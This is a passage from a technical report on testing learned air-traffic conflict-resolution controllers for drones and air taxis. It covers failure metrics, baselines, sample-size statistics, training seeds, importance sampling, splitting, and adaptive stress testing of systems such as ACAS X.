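With a 50-metre minimum, two drones that pass 40 metres apart have a severity of 0.2, two that pass 5 metres apart have a severity of 0.9, and two that collide have a severity of 1. In Aziz and Wei's set-up, a pair can reach a severity of 0.98 before it counts as a near mid-air collision, because the minimum is 5 miles and the near mid-air threshold is only 500 feet. Two aircraft half a mile apart add as much to the time in loss of separation as two aircraft 4.9 miles apart, so at least one threshold between 500 feet and 5 miles would help distinguish them.

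The average severity of a controller's losses can rise even when the controller becomes safer. A controller with 80 losses of severity 0.1 and 20 of severity 0.8 has an average of 0.24. If an update removes the 80 mild losses and changes nothing else, the average rises to 0.8. Counting the losses in each severity band avoids this problem.

Some studies go further and estimate collisions. Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, simulated air taxis and counted an approach within 150 metres as a near mid-air collision and one within 10 metres as a collision. In 1,000 flight hours without any intervention, about 1 in 200 near mid-air collisions was also a collision. They then assumed that ACAS X, an onboard collision-avoidance system, would prevent all but 0.5% of near mid-air collisions. Together, these factors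 give one collision for every 40,000 simulated near mid-air collisions.

The estimate is useful for comparing a controller with a safety target expressed in collisions per flight hour. It adds nothing to a comparison between controllers or loads, since the same two factors multiply every result. But those factors may not be constant. On random straight paths, about 1 in 15 approaches within 150 metres would also come within 10 metres. The simulation's figure of 1 in 200 is probably lower because its routes are fixed, and a controller that changes how aircraft approach each other could also change it. ACAS X may also work less well when several aircraft are close at once, which would make the estimate too low in dense traffic.

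### Conflicts created and options lost

Ribeiro and colleagues measure how much a controller disturbs the traffic with the domino effect parameter:

(conflicts with the controller on − conflicts with it off) ÷ conflicts with it off

If a scenario has 1,000 conflicts with the controller off and 1,300 with it on, the parameter is 0.3. It is negative if the controller reduces the total. For example, a controller that prevents 400 of those 1,000 conflicts by acting early and creates 100 others gets −0.3, and so does one that prevents 300 and creates none. The parameter therefore measures the net change in conflicts, not the number of secondary conflicts. To find that number, the tester has to compare the two runs and count the pairs that came into conflict only with the controller on.

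This measure can give an early warning. At a given load, a controller may still resolve almost every conflict while the number of conflicts already climbs much faster than it does without avoidance. In somewhat heavier traffic, there may be too many extra conflicts to resolve.

A tester should also record how often the controller had no safe option. Whenever a conflict begins, the simulator can save its state and try each available manoeuvre from there, with the other aircraft holding course. For a controller that changes only speed, this means trying a range of steady speeds. If every manoeuvre leads to a loss of separation, the aircraft could not have prevented it alone. Other aircraft might have made room for it, so the count can overstate how often a loss of separation was unavoidable.

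The next step is to find the last moment in the recording when a safe option existed. If a safe option existed two minutes earlier, the controller missed it, and better training might help. If none existed even when the aircraft entered the sector, either the entry was unfair or the traffic needed more than speed changes. The report should give these cases separately at each traffic load.

Aziz and Wei's results contain indirect evidence of such a limit. In the heaviest traffic on the layout with a merge and a crossing, time in loss of separation ranged from 215 to 1,271 seconds across the four networks, a sixfold difference. On the random routes it ranged only from 3,525 to 4,421 seconds. When four different networks do about equally badly, the cause is more likely to be something they share. These networks faced the same traffic and could only change speed, and Aziz and Wei also think the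 restriction to speed changes limited them.

### Delay, distance and energy

If aircraft can hover, a controller could avoid most losses of separation by stopping all of them. Every safety figure therefore needs an efficiency figure next to it, and some efficiency figures are much better than others.

The share of flight time spent near the desired speed is a convenient but crude measure. Suppose two aircraft each have 60 miles to fly at a desired speed of 110 knots, which would take about 33 minutes. One flies at 99 knots all the way and arrives less than 4 minutes late, but it scores 0% because it is never within 10 knots of its desired speed. The other hovers for 10 minutes and then flies at 110 knots, so it arrives 10 minutes late but scores 77%.

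Chen and colleagues record airborne and ground delay, which passengers notice, and the number of speed instructions. Their system can hold aircraft on the ground when a crossing or merge downstream is full, so measuring only airborne delay would miss the time aircraft spend waiting on the ground. They count early flights as having zero delay, which stops those flights from cancelling out late ones in the average. The number of instructions matters because each speed change uses energy and adds to the pilot's work.

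When traffic exceeds the airspace's capacity, the queue keeps growing, so throughput in vehicles per hour is a better measure than average delay.

Distance flown is a poor substitute for delay. When Ribeiro and colleagues let their policy also change altitude, its drones flew shorter paths than those under the geometric rule but took slightly longer because they flew more slowly. In the experiment by Groot and colleagues, drones covered less horizontal distance per altitude change as traffic got denser because they slowed down to avoid others, so the shorter distance did not mean better efficiency.

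An average, or even a median, can also miss the few flights that are affected most. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulates electric air taxis crossing a sector under a geometric rule for resolving conflicts, with 10 to 60 aircraft present at the start. It calculates the extra energy each aircraft used to avoid the others, over about 72,000 crossings. The median was below 1.5% at every density. The 95th percentile ranged from 3.84% to 5.3%, and the worst cases in the densest traffic reached 44%.

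Zongo and Wei conclude that a reserve of 4% to 5% would cover the vast majority of crossings. It would, but at the density with the highest 95th percentile, more than one flight in twenty would need more than 5%, which is more than three aircraft in a sector of 60. The extra energy is small, though, because the sector is 20 miles across and takes less than 8 minutes to cross at their cruising speed. Even a 44% overhead equals the energy of about three minutes of cruising. It would matter more on a trip through several crowded sectors. The power model covers only cruising flight, and nobody has checked its numbers against flight tests, so these percentages are better for comparing traffic loads than for setting a reserve.

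Ground traffic needs the same mix of measures. *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations* (2026) tests a learned controller that routes aircraft between runways and gates at an airport modelled on Changsha's. It reports the success rate, two kinds of conflict, detours, excess time and computing time at several traffic densities. At the highest density, the success rate was 96.84%, the head-on conflict rate was 0.228%, and the proximity conflict rate was 12.18%. If these are all shares of flights, most of the aircraft that came too close to another still counted as successes. Reporting only the success rate would have left out the main safety problem.

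Sometimes one method is best on every measure. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) compares methods for air taxis in two scenarios, one where eight routes merge and one where two cross. Over 25 episodes per scenario, the proposed method had the lowest share of near-collisions and the shortest average travel time. More often, the tester has to decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. Chen and colleagues treat safety as a target and then look for the most efficient way to meet it.

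The training reward also combines safety and efficiency in one number, but it is a bad choice for a test because the policy has learned to increase it, including by exploiting any loopholes in it.

### No avoidance and a geometric rule

Aziz and Wei compare only learned networks, so their results can't fully separate the effect of harder traffic from that of a controller coping less well. The rate per pair is a rough substitute for a baseline, because without avoidance the number of conflicts grows about as fast as the number of pairs. It is better to run the same scenarios twice more at each load, once with no avoidance and once with a geometric rule.

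The run without avoidance measures how many failures the traffic produces by itself. Dividing the controller's failures by that number gives the share that the controller did not prevent. In the experiment by Groot and colleagues, the estimated losses of separation without avoidance rise from about 28 per 1,000 altitude changes at the lightest density, the figure given earlier, to about 340 at the heaviest. The geometric rule prevented roughly 90% of them at both densities. The learned policies prevented a little over 80% at the lightest density and about 93% at the heaviest, even though their number of failures increased.

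Running the rule in the same traffic shows how many losses a simple method could have prevented. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one policy at 4 drones per square nautical mile and tested it at 2, 4 and 6. With control of heading and speed, the policy had fewer losses than the rule at 2, about as many at 4 and more at 6. Losses would have increased with density in any case, but the rule did better at 6, so part of the problem was the policy. They suspect that its input, limited to the four nearest drones, left out too much at that density.

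Groot and colleagues found the opposite, with the rule doing better in light traffic and the learned policies doing better in the heaviest. The two experiments differ in several ways, including that Groot and colleagues trained a separate policy for each density and that most of their drones never reacted. A claim that learned controllers do better or worse than geometric rules in dense traffic therefore needs to state the training density.

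A badly tuned rule makes any learned controller look good, so the tester should tune the rule at each load, or at least try several look-ahead times and report the best. The three studies here that use a rule all start from a method called modified voltage potential, but they set it up differently. Ribeiro and colleagues used a look-ahead time of 300 seconds because that worked best in their simulation, but they warn that such a long look-ahead would probably do worse when positions are uncertain. Zongo and Wei used 90 seconds. Groot and colleagues applied the method only to climbing or descending drones.

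### Ratios and absolute differences

Groot and colleagues' learned policies had 88% more losses of separation than the geometric rule at the lightest traffic density and 30% fewer at the heaviest. These percentages make the harm in light traffic look much larger than the benefit in heavy traffic.

In absolute terms, the 30% decrease is larger than the 88% increase. The increase amounts to only 2.3 extra losses per 1,000 altitude changes, because losses are rare in light traffic under either method, while the decrease amounts to 10.5 fewer. The ratio is better for judging how well each method handles a given kind of traffic, but an operator needs the absolute difference to work out the total number of losses.

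If a fleet flies only at these two densities, the learned policies have fewer losses overall when more than about 18% of altitude changes happen in the heavy traffic. The heavy traffic has twelve times as many drones, and so about twelve times as many altitude changes an hour. Traffic therefore has to be that heavy only about 2% of the time for the learned policies to have fewer losses overall.

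## How many runs are needed at each load

If a controller completes 250 test episodes without a loss of separation, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1.2% per episode. A controller with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^250 chance of completing all 250 without a failure, which is 5% at p = 1.2%. A controller that fails in 1% of episodes would still have a clean record 8% of the time.

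Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a rule for any number of runs. When p is small, n × p has to equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs ≈ 3 / n

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. With one failure it takes about 47,000 runs, with two 63,000, and with three 78,000. Repeating the same traffic with the same random numbers adds no evidence, because the runs are not independent. The bound applies only to traffic like that in the test.

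A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good controllers. A controller that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a failure rate about 13 times lower than the limit. A rule that allows up to three failures in about 77,500 runs gives the same 95% confidence, and the controller at half the limit would pass 46% of the time. The tester has to choose between these rules before seeing any results.

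### Why light traffic costs the most

Showing a lower failure rate takes more runs, so a tester needs more of them in light traffic, where any decent method rarely fails. Suppose a learned policy has to be at least as safe as the geometric rule in the drone experiment by Groot and colleagues. To show that it matches the rule's loss rate, the policy would have to make about 1,140 altitude changes without losing separation at the lightest density, but only 86 at the heaviest, where the rule lost separation about 13 times as often.

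Altitude changes also accumulate more slowly in light traffic. At the lightest density, Groot and colleagues had about 10 drones changing altitude at any moment, compared with 124 at the heaviest, so each altitude change takes about 12 times as long to collect. The light test also needs about 13 times as many altitude changes, which brings the total to roughly 160 times as much simulated time. The difference in computing is smaller, because an hour with fewer drones takes less computing to simulate.

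Even a long series of tests without a failure may provide little evidence about how the controller handles situations with several intruders. Under the gas model, only about 25 in 1,000 conflict situations in very light traffic are of this kind. If the controller handles all 25, its failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 11%.

### Making a claim about several loads

If a tester reports a 95% bound at each of six loads, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the loads, leaving 0.83% for each. The 3 in the formula then becomes the natural logarithm of 120, or 4.8. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 at all six loads therefore takes about 48,000 clean runs at each load, or 287,000 in total.

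The correction is necessary if the tester wants all six bounds to hold at once, or plans to approve the controller at whichever loads it passes. If the controller must pass at every load or be rejected altogether, 30,000 runs at each load are enough without the correction. A controller that is unsafe at one load then has at most a 5% chance of being approved, because it has to pass at that load.

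Testers can also set a traffic limit with fewer runs. They fix the order of the loads in advance, test them one by one, approve each load that passes and stop at the first that fails. This also needs only 30,000 runs per load, because a wrong approval can happen only if the first unsafe load in the sequence passes. But one failed load blocks all the later ones, so the loads that matter most in service should come first.

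### Comparing two methods

A comparison needs enough runs to detect a real difference, and the chance of detecting it is the test's power. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and ask for 80% power. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each method is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% risk and the 80% power. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of runs. For the loss rates that Groot and colleagues report, treating each altitude change as independent and as having at most one loss, the formula gives:

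| Drones per square nautical mile | Losses per 1,000, geometric rule | Losses per 1,000, learned policy | Altitude changes needed per method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 | 11,000 |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 | 62,000 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 2,100,000 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 61,000 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | 4,100 |

The paper's text and tables don't give the number of altitude changes in the test or uncertainty intervals for these rates. The paper reports that learning levelled off after about 20,000 altitude changes in training. If the test had also used 20,000 per method at each density, chance in the test traffic could plausibly explain the differences at 100, 150 and 200, but not those at 25, 50 and 300.

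If the test was at least moderately large, the table therefore gives reasonable support for the broad pattern that the rule does better in light traffic and the learned policy does better in the heaviest. It does not support a ranking at the three middle densities. The learned policy's advantage at 100 and its disadvantage at 200 could both be noise.

A tester who compares methods at six loads also has a 26% chance of finding at least one false difference if the methods are equally safe. Bonferroni's correction would raise the 11,000 altitude changes in the first row to about 17,000. Holm's method is a little less strict. It tests the difference with the smallest p-value at one-sixth of 5%, the next smallest at one-fifth of 5%, and so on, stopping at the first difference that is not significant.

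Running both methods in the same traffic can reduce the number of runs needed, because scenarios in which both fail or both succeed don't help show which is better. Suppose that at a density of 150, both methods lost separation in the same 10 of every 1,000 altitude changes, the rule alone lost it in another 2.3, and the learned policy alone in another 2.0. The test would then need about 375,000 altitude changes instead of 2.1 million. That is still a lot of simulation to detect a 2% difference, which hardly any operator would care about. It is more useful to choose, before testing, the smallest difference that would change the decision and plan enough runs to detect it.

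### Failures that come in groups

The formulas so far treat runs as independent, but aircraft within the same run are not independent of each other. They share the same traffic, and one bad manoeuvre can cause several losses of separation. For example, the two losses in Brittain and Wei's test were probably one event in 200 runs, not two independent failures among 6,000 aircraft.

If a test has 100 episodes of 20 flights each, and 40 of the 2,000 flights lose separation, the failure rate is 2%. If the flights were independent, the standard error would be √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000), or 0.31 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be 1.4% to 2.6%.

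Now suppose that the 40 failures happened in 10 episodes, four in each. The tester can account for this clustering by counting failures per episode and using the spread of those counts. The average is 0.4 failures per episode and the standard deviation is 1.21. Dividing the standard deviation by √100 gives a standard error of 0.121 failures per episode, and dividing that by 20 flights gives 0.60 percentage points. The interval now runs from 0.8% to 3.2%, and the 2,000 flights give only about as much precision as 540 independent ones.

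To plan a test, the tester can estimate this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of flights per episode and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two flights in the same episode. In the example r is about 0.14, and the design effect is 3.7. With the same r and only five flights per episode, it would be 1.6. Dense episodes therefore supply more flights, but each flight adds less information. Running more episodes is better than making each one longer or fuller, and a small pilot test can supply the value of r.

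### Differences between training runs

Testing a single trained policy can't show whether it was a lucky product of its training, no matter how many episodes are run. Training starts from a random seed, which sets the network's initial values and other chance events, and the same procedure can produce very different policies from different seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) gives an example with robot arms, in which four policies of the same type, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes.

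If an operator plans to install one policy and never retrain it, all the test episodes should go to that policy. The number of training seeds matters when the claim is about a training method, such as "training in dense traffic is safer", or when the developer will retrain the controller.

Suppose that policies from one training method fail in 2% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds. The variance of the measured average is

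(variance between seeds / number of seeds) + (variance between episodes / total number of episodes)

With 10,000 episodes in total, the standard error depends mostly on how many policies share them:

| Policies trained | Episodes per policy | Standard error, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.20 |

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses a fuller version of this formula that also separates out the effect of the test map. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent, with 30 seeds each, to pick up a ball in a small grid world, and re-evaluated every agent three times. About ten seeds per kind were enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the final success rate. Comparing yes-or-no verdicts on whether each agent had learned the task would have taken about a hundred seeds per kind, because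 76% of the variation in those verdicts was evaluation noise. A load test should likewise record each policy's failure rate, since counting only how many policies passed discards much of that information.

Recent advice on the number of seeds varies with the purpose. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, recommends at least five training runs and encourages 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Two-thirds of the 66 papers it reviewed did not adequately account for variation between runs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) settled on ten seeds in *CRAX* after training safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

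Small numbers of seeds can also give false reassurance. On two of the tasks in Tomilin and colleagues' study, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a case in which about 5% of training runs turned out very badly. Ten runs would include none of these about 60% of the time, and describing the results accurately took around 20 to 30 runs. By the same rule of 3/n, a developer needs about 60 training runs without a bad policy to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs produce one.

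Detecting small differences between training methods takes even more seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on language models, calculates that if results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each method needs 16 seeds to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. In the Delft comparison, if luck in training makes loss rates vary between policies with a standard deviation of 20%, confirming the gap at a density of 200 would take about 27 trained policies, and confirming the gap at 150 would take about 500, however many altitude changes each policy flew.

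For most comparisons between training methods, five seeds is the minimum and ten is a sensible default. Running 20 to 60 seeds is for developers who need to know how often training goes badly wrong.

Fixing the seed doesn't always reproduce a policy. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared five pairs of repeated training runs. In four pairs, the two runs' safety costs differed more than twofold at some point during training.

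Researchers often summarise results across seeds with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This makes comparisons steadier but hides a bad seed even more than a plain average does. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the interquartile mean but also reports the lowest safety rate among its ten seeds, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

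### Importance sampling

When failures are very rare, even the smallest adequate test can require too many runs to be practical. Measuring a rate of 1 in a million with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 100 million runs. As an illustration, the lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) give a figure of five years on 16 parallel simulations for airliner-level safety.

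Importance sampling makes the conditions that lead to failure more common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Suppose that two pilots each respond late to an instruction 1% of the time, independently, and that a loss of separation follows only if both are late. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failures. With importance sampling, the tester would:

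1. Raise each pilot's chance of responding late to 50%. Both are then late in a quarter of the runs, which gives about 250 failures in 1,000 runs.
2. Give each failed run a weight, equal to its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. Here that is (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.0004.
3. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs. The result is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

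The standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.3 million runs to be as precise.

The example is easy because the cause of failure is known. With a learned controller it usually isn't, so the altered traffic has to come from another source, such as an adversary trained to cause failures. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) use this idea in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a presentation from NASA's Ames research centre. They call direct sampling inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures, but warn that speeding up the process may produce misleading probabilities.

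The main danger is that the altered traffic leaves out a type of failure. Suppose a loss of separation also happens whenever a radio message goes missing, which occurs once in 2,000 runs, and the tester's altered traffic never includes a missing message. The true failure rate is now 6 in 10,000, but the estimate is still 1 in 10,000, with the same small standard error. More runs would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. Testers commonly check that the weights of all runs, failed or not, average one. Here they would average 0.9995, which is too close to one to reveal the problem.

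Leaving missing messages at their ordinary frequency helps less than one might expect, because most of the failures they cause happen when both pilots respond on time, which they now do in only a quarter of the runs. In about 88% of tests with 1,000 runs, no run would have both a missing message and two prompt pilots, and the estimate would usually stay far too low. In the other 12%, a single run with a weight of 3.9 would push the estimate to about 40 in 10,000.

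Mixing in runs from ordinary traffic limits such jumps. If one run in five comes from the ordinary distribution, and the weights account for the mixture, no weight can exceed five. But those 200 ordinary runs would probably contain no missing messages, so the tester needs a separate search for failure types.

Weights are harder to control in dense traffic because each run has more chance events, and the weights multiply over all of them. Suppose each event has a 1% probability and the tester doubles it to 2%. With 100 events per run, 10,000 weighted runs are worth about 6,000 ordinary ones for estimating averages. With 1,000 events, they are worth about 60. It is therefore better to alter only a few events that matter, such as the timing of the closest intruders, than to make every condition in a crowded sector slightly worse.

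### Splitting

Splitting does not change the probabilities, but uses more of the computing on runs that are already heading toward a failure. The tester chooses a series of milestones on the way to a failure. For a 5-mile separation minimum, these could be the first times any two aircraft come within 10, 8, 6.5 and 5 miles of each other.

The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the simulator's state whenever one reaches the first milestone. If 100 runs reach it, the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1. The next 1,000 runs start from those saved states, with new random numbers, and the tester counts how many reach 8 miles. If a tenth of the runs advance at each of the four stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, after 4,000 partial runs. If the restarted runs were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling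 would need about 280,000 full runs to match it. In practice, many restarted runs share the same early history, so the real error is larger. Repeating the procedure several times gives a better estimate of that error.

No weights are needed, which helps in long or crowded episodes. But the simulator must be able to save and restore its complete state, and there must be randomness after the restart. If the policy is deterministic and only the starting positions are random, every copy of a saved run will end the same way.

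Splitting can miss failures too. Two aircraft on parallel routes 6 miles apart pass the first three milestones without being in danger, while a head-on pair 12 miles apart may already be in serious danger. If the measure is current distance, most restarts would go to the harmless pair. The predicted distance at closest approach is a better measure, though it would still miss a policy that suddenly turns towards a neighbour after a safe approach.

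*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both estimating failure probabilities and falsification, which is the search for individual failures. Load tests should use both, because a search can find failure types that the estimate should include. A load test that uses importance sampling or splitting should also run some ordinary episodes at a load where failures are common enough to count, and check that the two estimates agree there.

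### Fixing the criteria before the test

These calculations assume that the tester chose the number of runs and the pass rule before seeing the results. A controller exactly at the permitted failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If its developer makes ten small changes that don't improve it and tests each version on new traffic, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes. Reusing the same traffic creates a different problem, because the developer can fix only the failures that the test revealed and leave similar ones in place.

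Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, give a good example of how to prevent this. They tested whether an alarm for a small simulated car, which has to avoid six others, would warn of collisions that 15 distance-based and time-based detectors missed. The car's controller plans by solving an optimisation problem at every step and is not learned. The alarm measures how much effort the safety constraints require from the controller.

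Each part of the work used separate scenarios: a pilot set of 100 to check that everything ran, a set of 500 to tune the alarm thresholds, and a test set of 2,000. The test set was opened only after every threshold was fixed. The pass rule, also fixed in advance, required the new alarm alone to give a timely warning in more than 0.5% of scenarios, judged by the lower end of the 95% interval. It did so in 85 of the 2,000 test scenarios, or 4.25%, with an interval of 3.45% to 5.23%.

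The rule was easy to pass. Seventeen scenarios would have been enough, and the older detectors would have passed too, since in 18 scenarios only they gave a timely warning. Passing could show that the new alarm adds something, but not that it is better than the older detectors. A test of 2,000 scenarios was large enough because they were so dangerous that 316 ended in a collision. A controller that fails once in 10,000 runs would probably not fail at all in a test of that size.

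Chahine and colleagues are also careful about a test they had not settled in advance, in which they reran the 85 scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of the collisions, but they point out that they had not tried braking at other times, so they can't yet attribute the benefit to the alarm. Reveron-Fonseca took a similar precaution by using software that opened his final set of maps only after he had committed the analysis, and prevented him from reopening them for a different one. He labelled comparisons he added after an early look at the results as exploratory.

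A fixed success threshold is not enough if the test has too few runs. *Controlling the Swarm* (Yu, 2026), a paper circulated for suggestions before peer review, compares two hand-designed controllers that steer 100 simulated agents into formation. The required success rate was 95%. One controller succeeded in 57 of 60 runs, exactly 95%, and the other in 55 of 60, or 91.7%. Both 95% intervals include the required rate, running from 86% to 98% for the first controller and from 82% to 96% for the second.

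Yu acknowledges that the intervals overlap and calls the comparison suggestive, but still treats it as a robust finding that the first controller reaches the threshold and the second doesn't. The data don't support that distinction. A controller with a true success rate of 91.7% would succeed in at least 57 of 60 runs about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would succeed in fewer than 57 about a third of the time. In another part of the study, the first controller succeeded in all 30 runs at the same settings.

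Sixty runs would have shown with 95% confidence that the success rate was above 95% only if every run had succeeded. Detecting a difference between success rates of 95% and 91.7% with 80% power would take about 875 runs of each controller.

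## Searching for failures instead of sampling them

Most random test runs of a fairly safe controller end without a failure. Adaptive stress testing replaces random sampling with a search program that chooses what goes wrong in the simulation and learns from each run how to cause a failure. The program also favours likely events. Otherwise it could make almost any controller fail, for example by swerving another car into the controlled car's path at the last moment, and the developer would learn nothing.

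### How the search works

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) divides the simulation into the system under test, which is the controller, and its environment. The searcher can't change the controller, but it controls the disturbances, which are chance events in the environment such as wind, sensor noise, errors in satellite positioning or the way another pilot flies. A model built from recorded data or expert judgement gives the probability of each disturbance.

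Write x for a disturbance, s for the state of the simulation, and p(x | s) for the probability of that disturbance in that state. The searcher looks for the sequence of disturbances with the largest value of

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure

In the radio example from the previous section, aircraft lose separation if two pilots both respond late (1 in 10,000) or if a message goes missing (1 in 2,000). A perfect search would return the missing message, because it is five times as likely.

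The reward has three parts. At every step, the searcher receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which penalizes less likely disturbances more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so their sum measures how likely the whole sequence is. A run that ends in failure gets a fixed bonus, or zero. A run that ends safely gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, so safe runs that come closer to failing get smaller penalties.

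The final penalty for a run without a failure has to outweigh the log-probability penalty for an unlikely failure. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁷ loses about 39 points. If the final penalty is the miss distance in miles, an ordinary run that misses by 5 miles could score better than that failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this by adding a large fixed penalty to every run that ends without a failure.

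Lee and colleagues had to test a compiled program that hid its internal state. Their searcher therefore chooses random seeds, not the disturbances themselves. Each seed fixes the random draws for one step, so replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which every branch is a seed:

1. From the start of the run, follow the branches with the highest scores, and now and then add a new seed as a new branch.
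2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
3. Add up the rewards, update the scores of the branches used, and save the run if it is the best so far.

A branch's score is Q + c × √(ln N / n). Q is the average reward collected after taking that branch, n is the number of times the search has taken it, and N is the number of times the search has reached the point where the branch starts. The second term favours branches the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.

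The alternative to tree search is to train a neural network to pick the disturbances, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that produces learned controllers. The trained network can be reused in new scenarios, whereas tree search has to start over for each one.

### Thirty-six seconds to a near mid-air collision

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X's logic comes from dynamic programming, which calculates the best advisory for each situation from a probability model, so ACAS X is not a learned controller in this report's sense.

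In the two-aircraft tests, both aircraft carried ACAS X, and the searcher controlled how the pilots flew when they had no advisory to follow. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

In one encounter, the two aircraft turn towards each other, which shortens the time to closest approach, and aircraft 1 changes its vertical speed twice. ACAS X then issues an advisory to aircraft 1. Before the pilot responds, the aircraft cross in altitude, so aircraft 1 begins its climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reverses the advisory, but the pilot's delay leaves too little time. After 36 seconds the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

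The probability density of this sequence is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure describes one exact set of turns and climbs. Many slightly different sets would end the same way, so it is not the chance of such an encounter, but it is useful for ranking failures found in similar encounters.

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The two-aircraft encounters started from positions typical of radar data. The three-aircraft encounters started with all three aircraft heading for the same point, and their search was half as long. The difference between the two collision rates therefore doesn't measure the effect of a third aircraft.

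But adding the third aircraft revealed a new kind of failure that testing only pairs could not have. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that settle which one climbs and which descends. In some encounters, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two. ACAS X then told all three to fly at the same vertical rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

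Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision under only one of the two systems, ACAS X or TCAS. They ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the searcher for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed, and the reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS failed. The 28 runs came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so many were probably variations on the same failure.

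Random sampling had already shown ACAS X to be safer than TCAS, with 17% fewer near mid-air collisions in the largest set, of about 75 million encounters. The search showed that ACAS X was weaker in some encounters where aircraft were climbing or descending fast, because it waits longer before alerting to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this sometimes left too little time. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

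### Hostile aircraft around a learned controller

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) searches for failures in a learned controller of the kind that Brittain and Wei introduced in 2019. In each episode, thirty aircraft fly along two crossing routes in the BlueSky simulator. Most follow the learned policy, which changes only their speed. The rest share one adversarial network, which also changes only speed and is trained with rewards for bringing them close to other aircraft. Their places in the traffic change at random during training.

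Because the reward has no term for likelihood, the search finds ways to cause failures but doesn't prioritize the most likely ones. Real pilots might never fly the way the hostile aircraft do.

The results are averages over 200 episodes. A failed aircraft is one that came within 3 nautical miles of another.

| Hostile aircraft | Failed aircraft, search | Failed aircraft, random actions | Failed per hostile aircraft, search | Failed per hostile aircraft, random actions |
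| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

With five hostile aircraft, the search is hardly better than random actions. The last two columns show that random actions caused about one failed aircraft per hostile aircraft throughout, while the search's rate fell by almost half.

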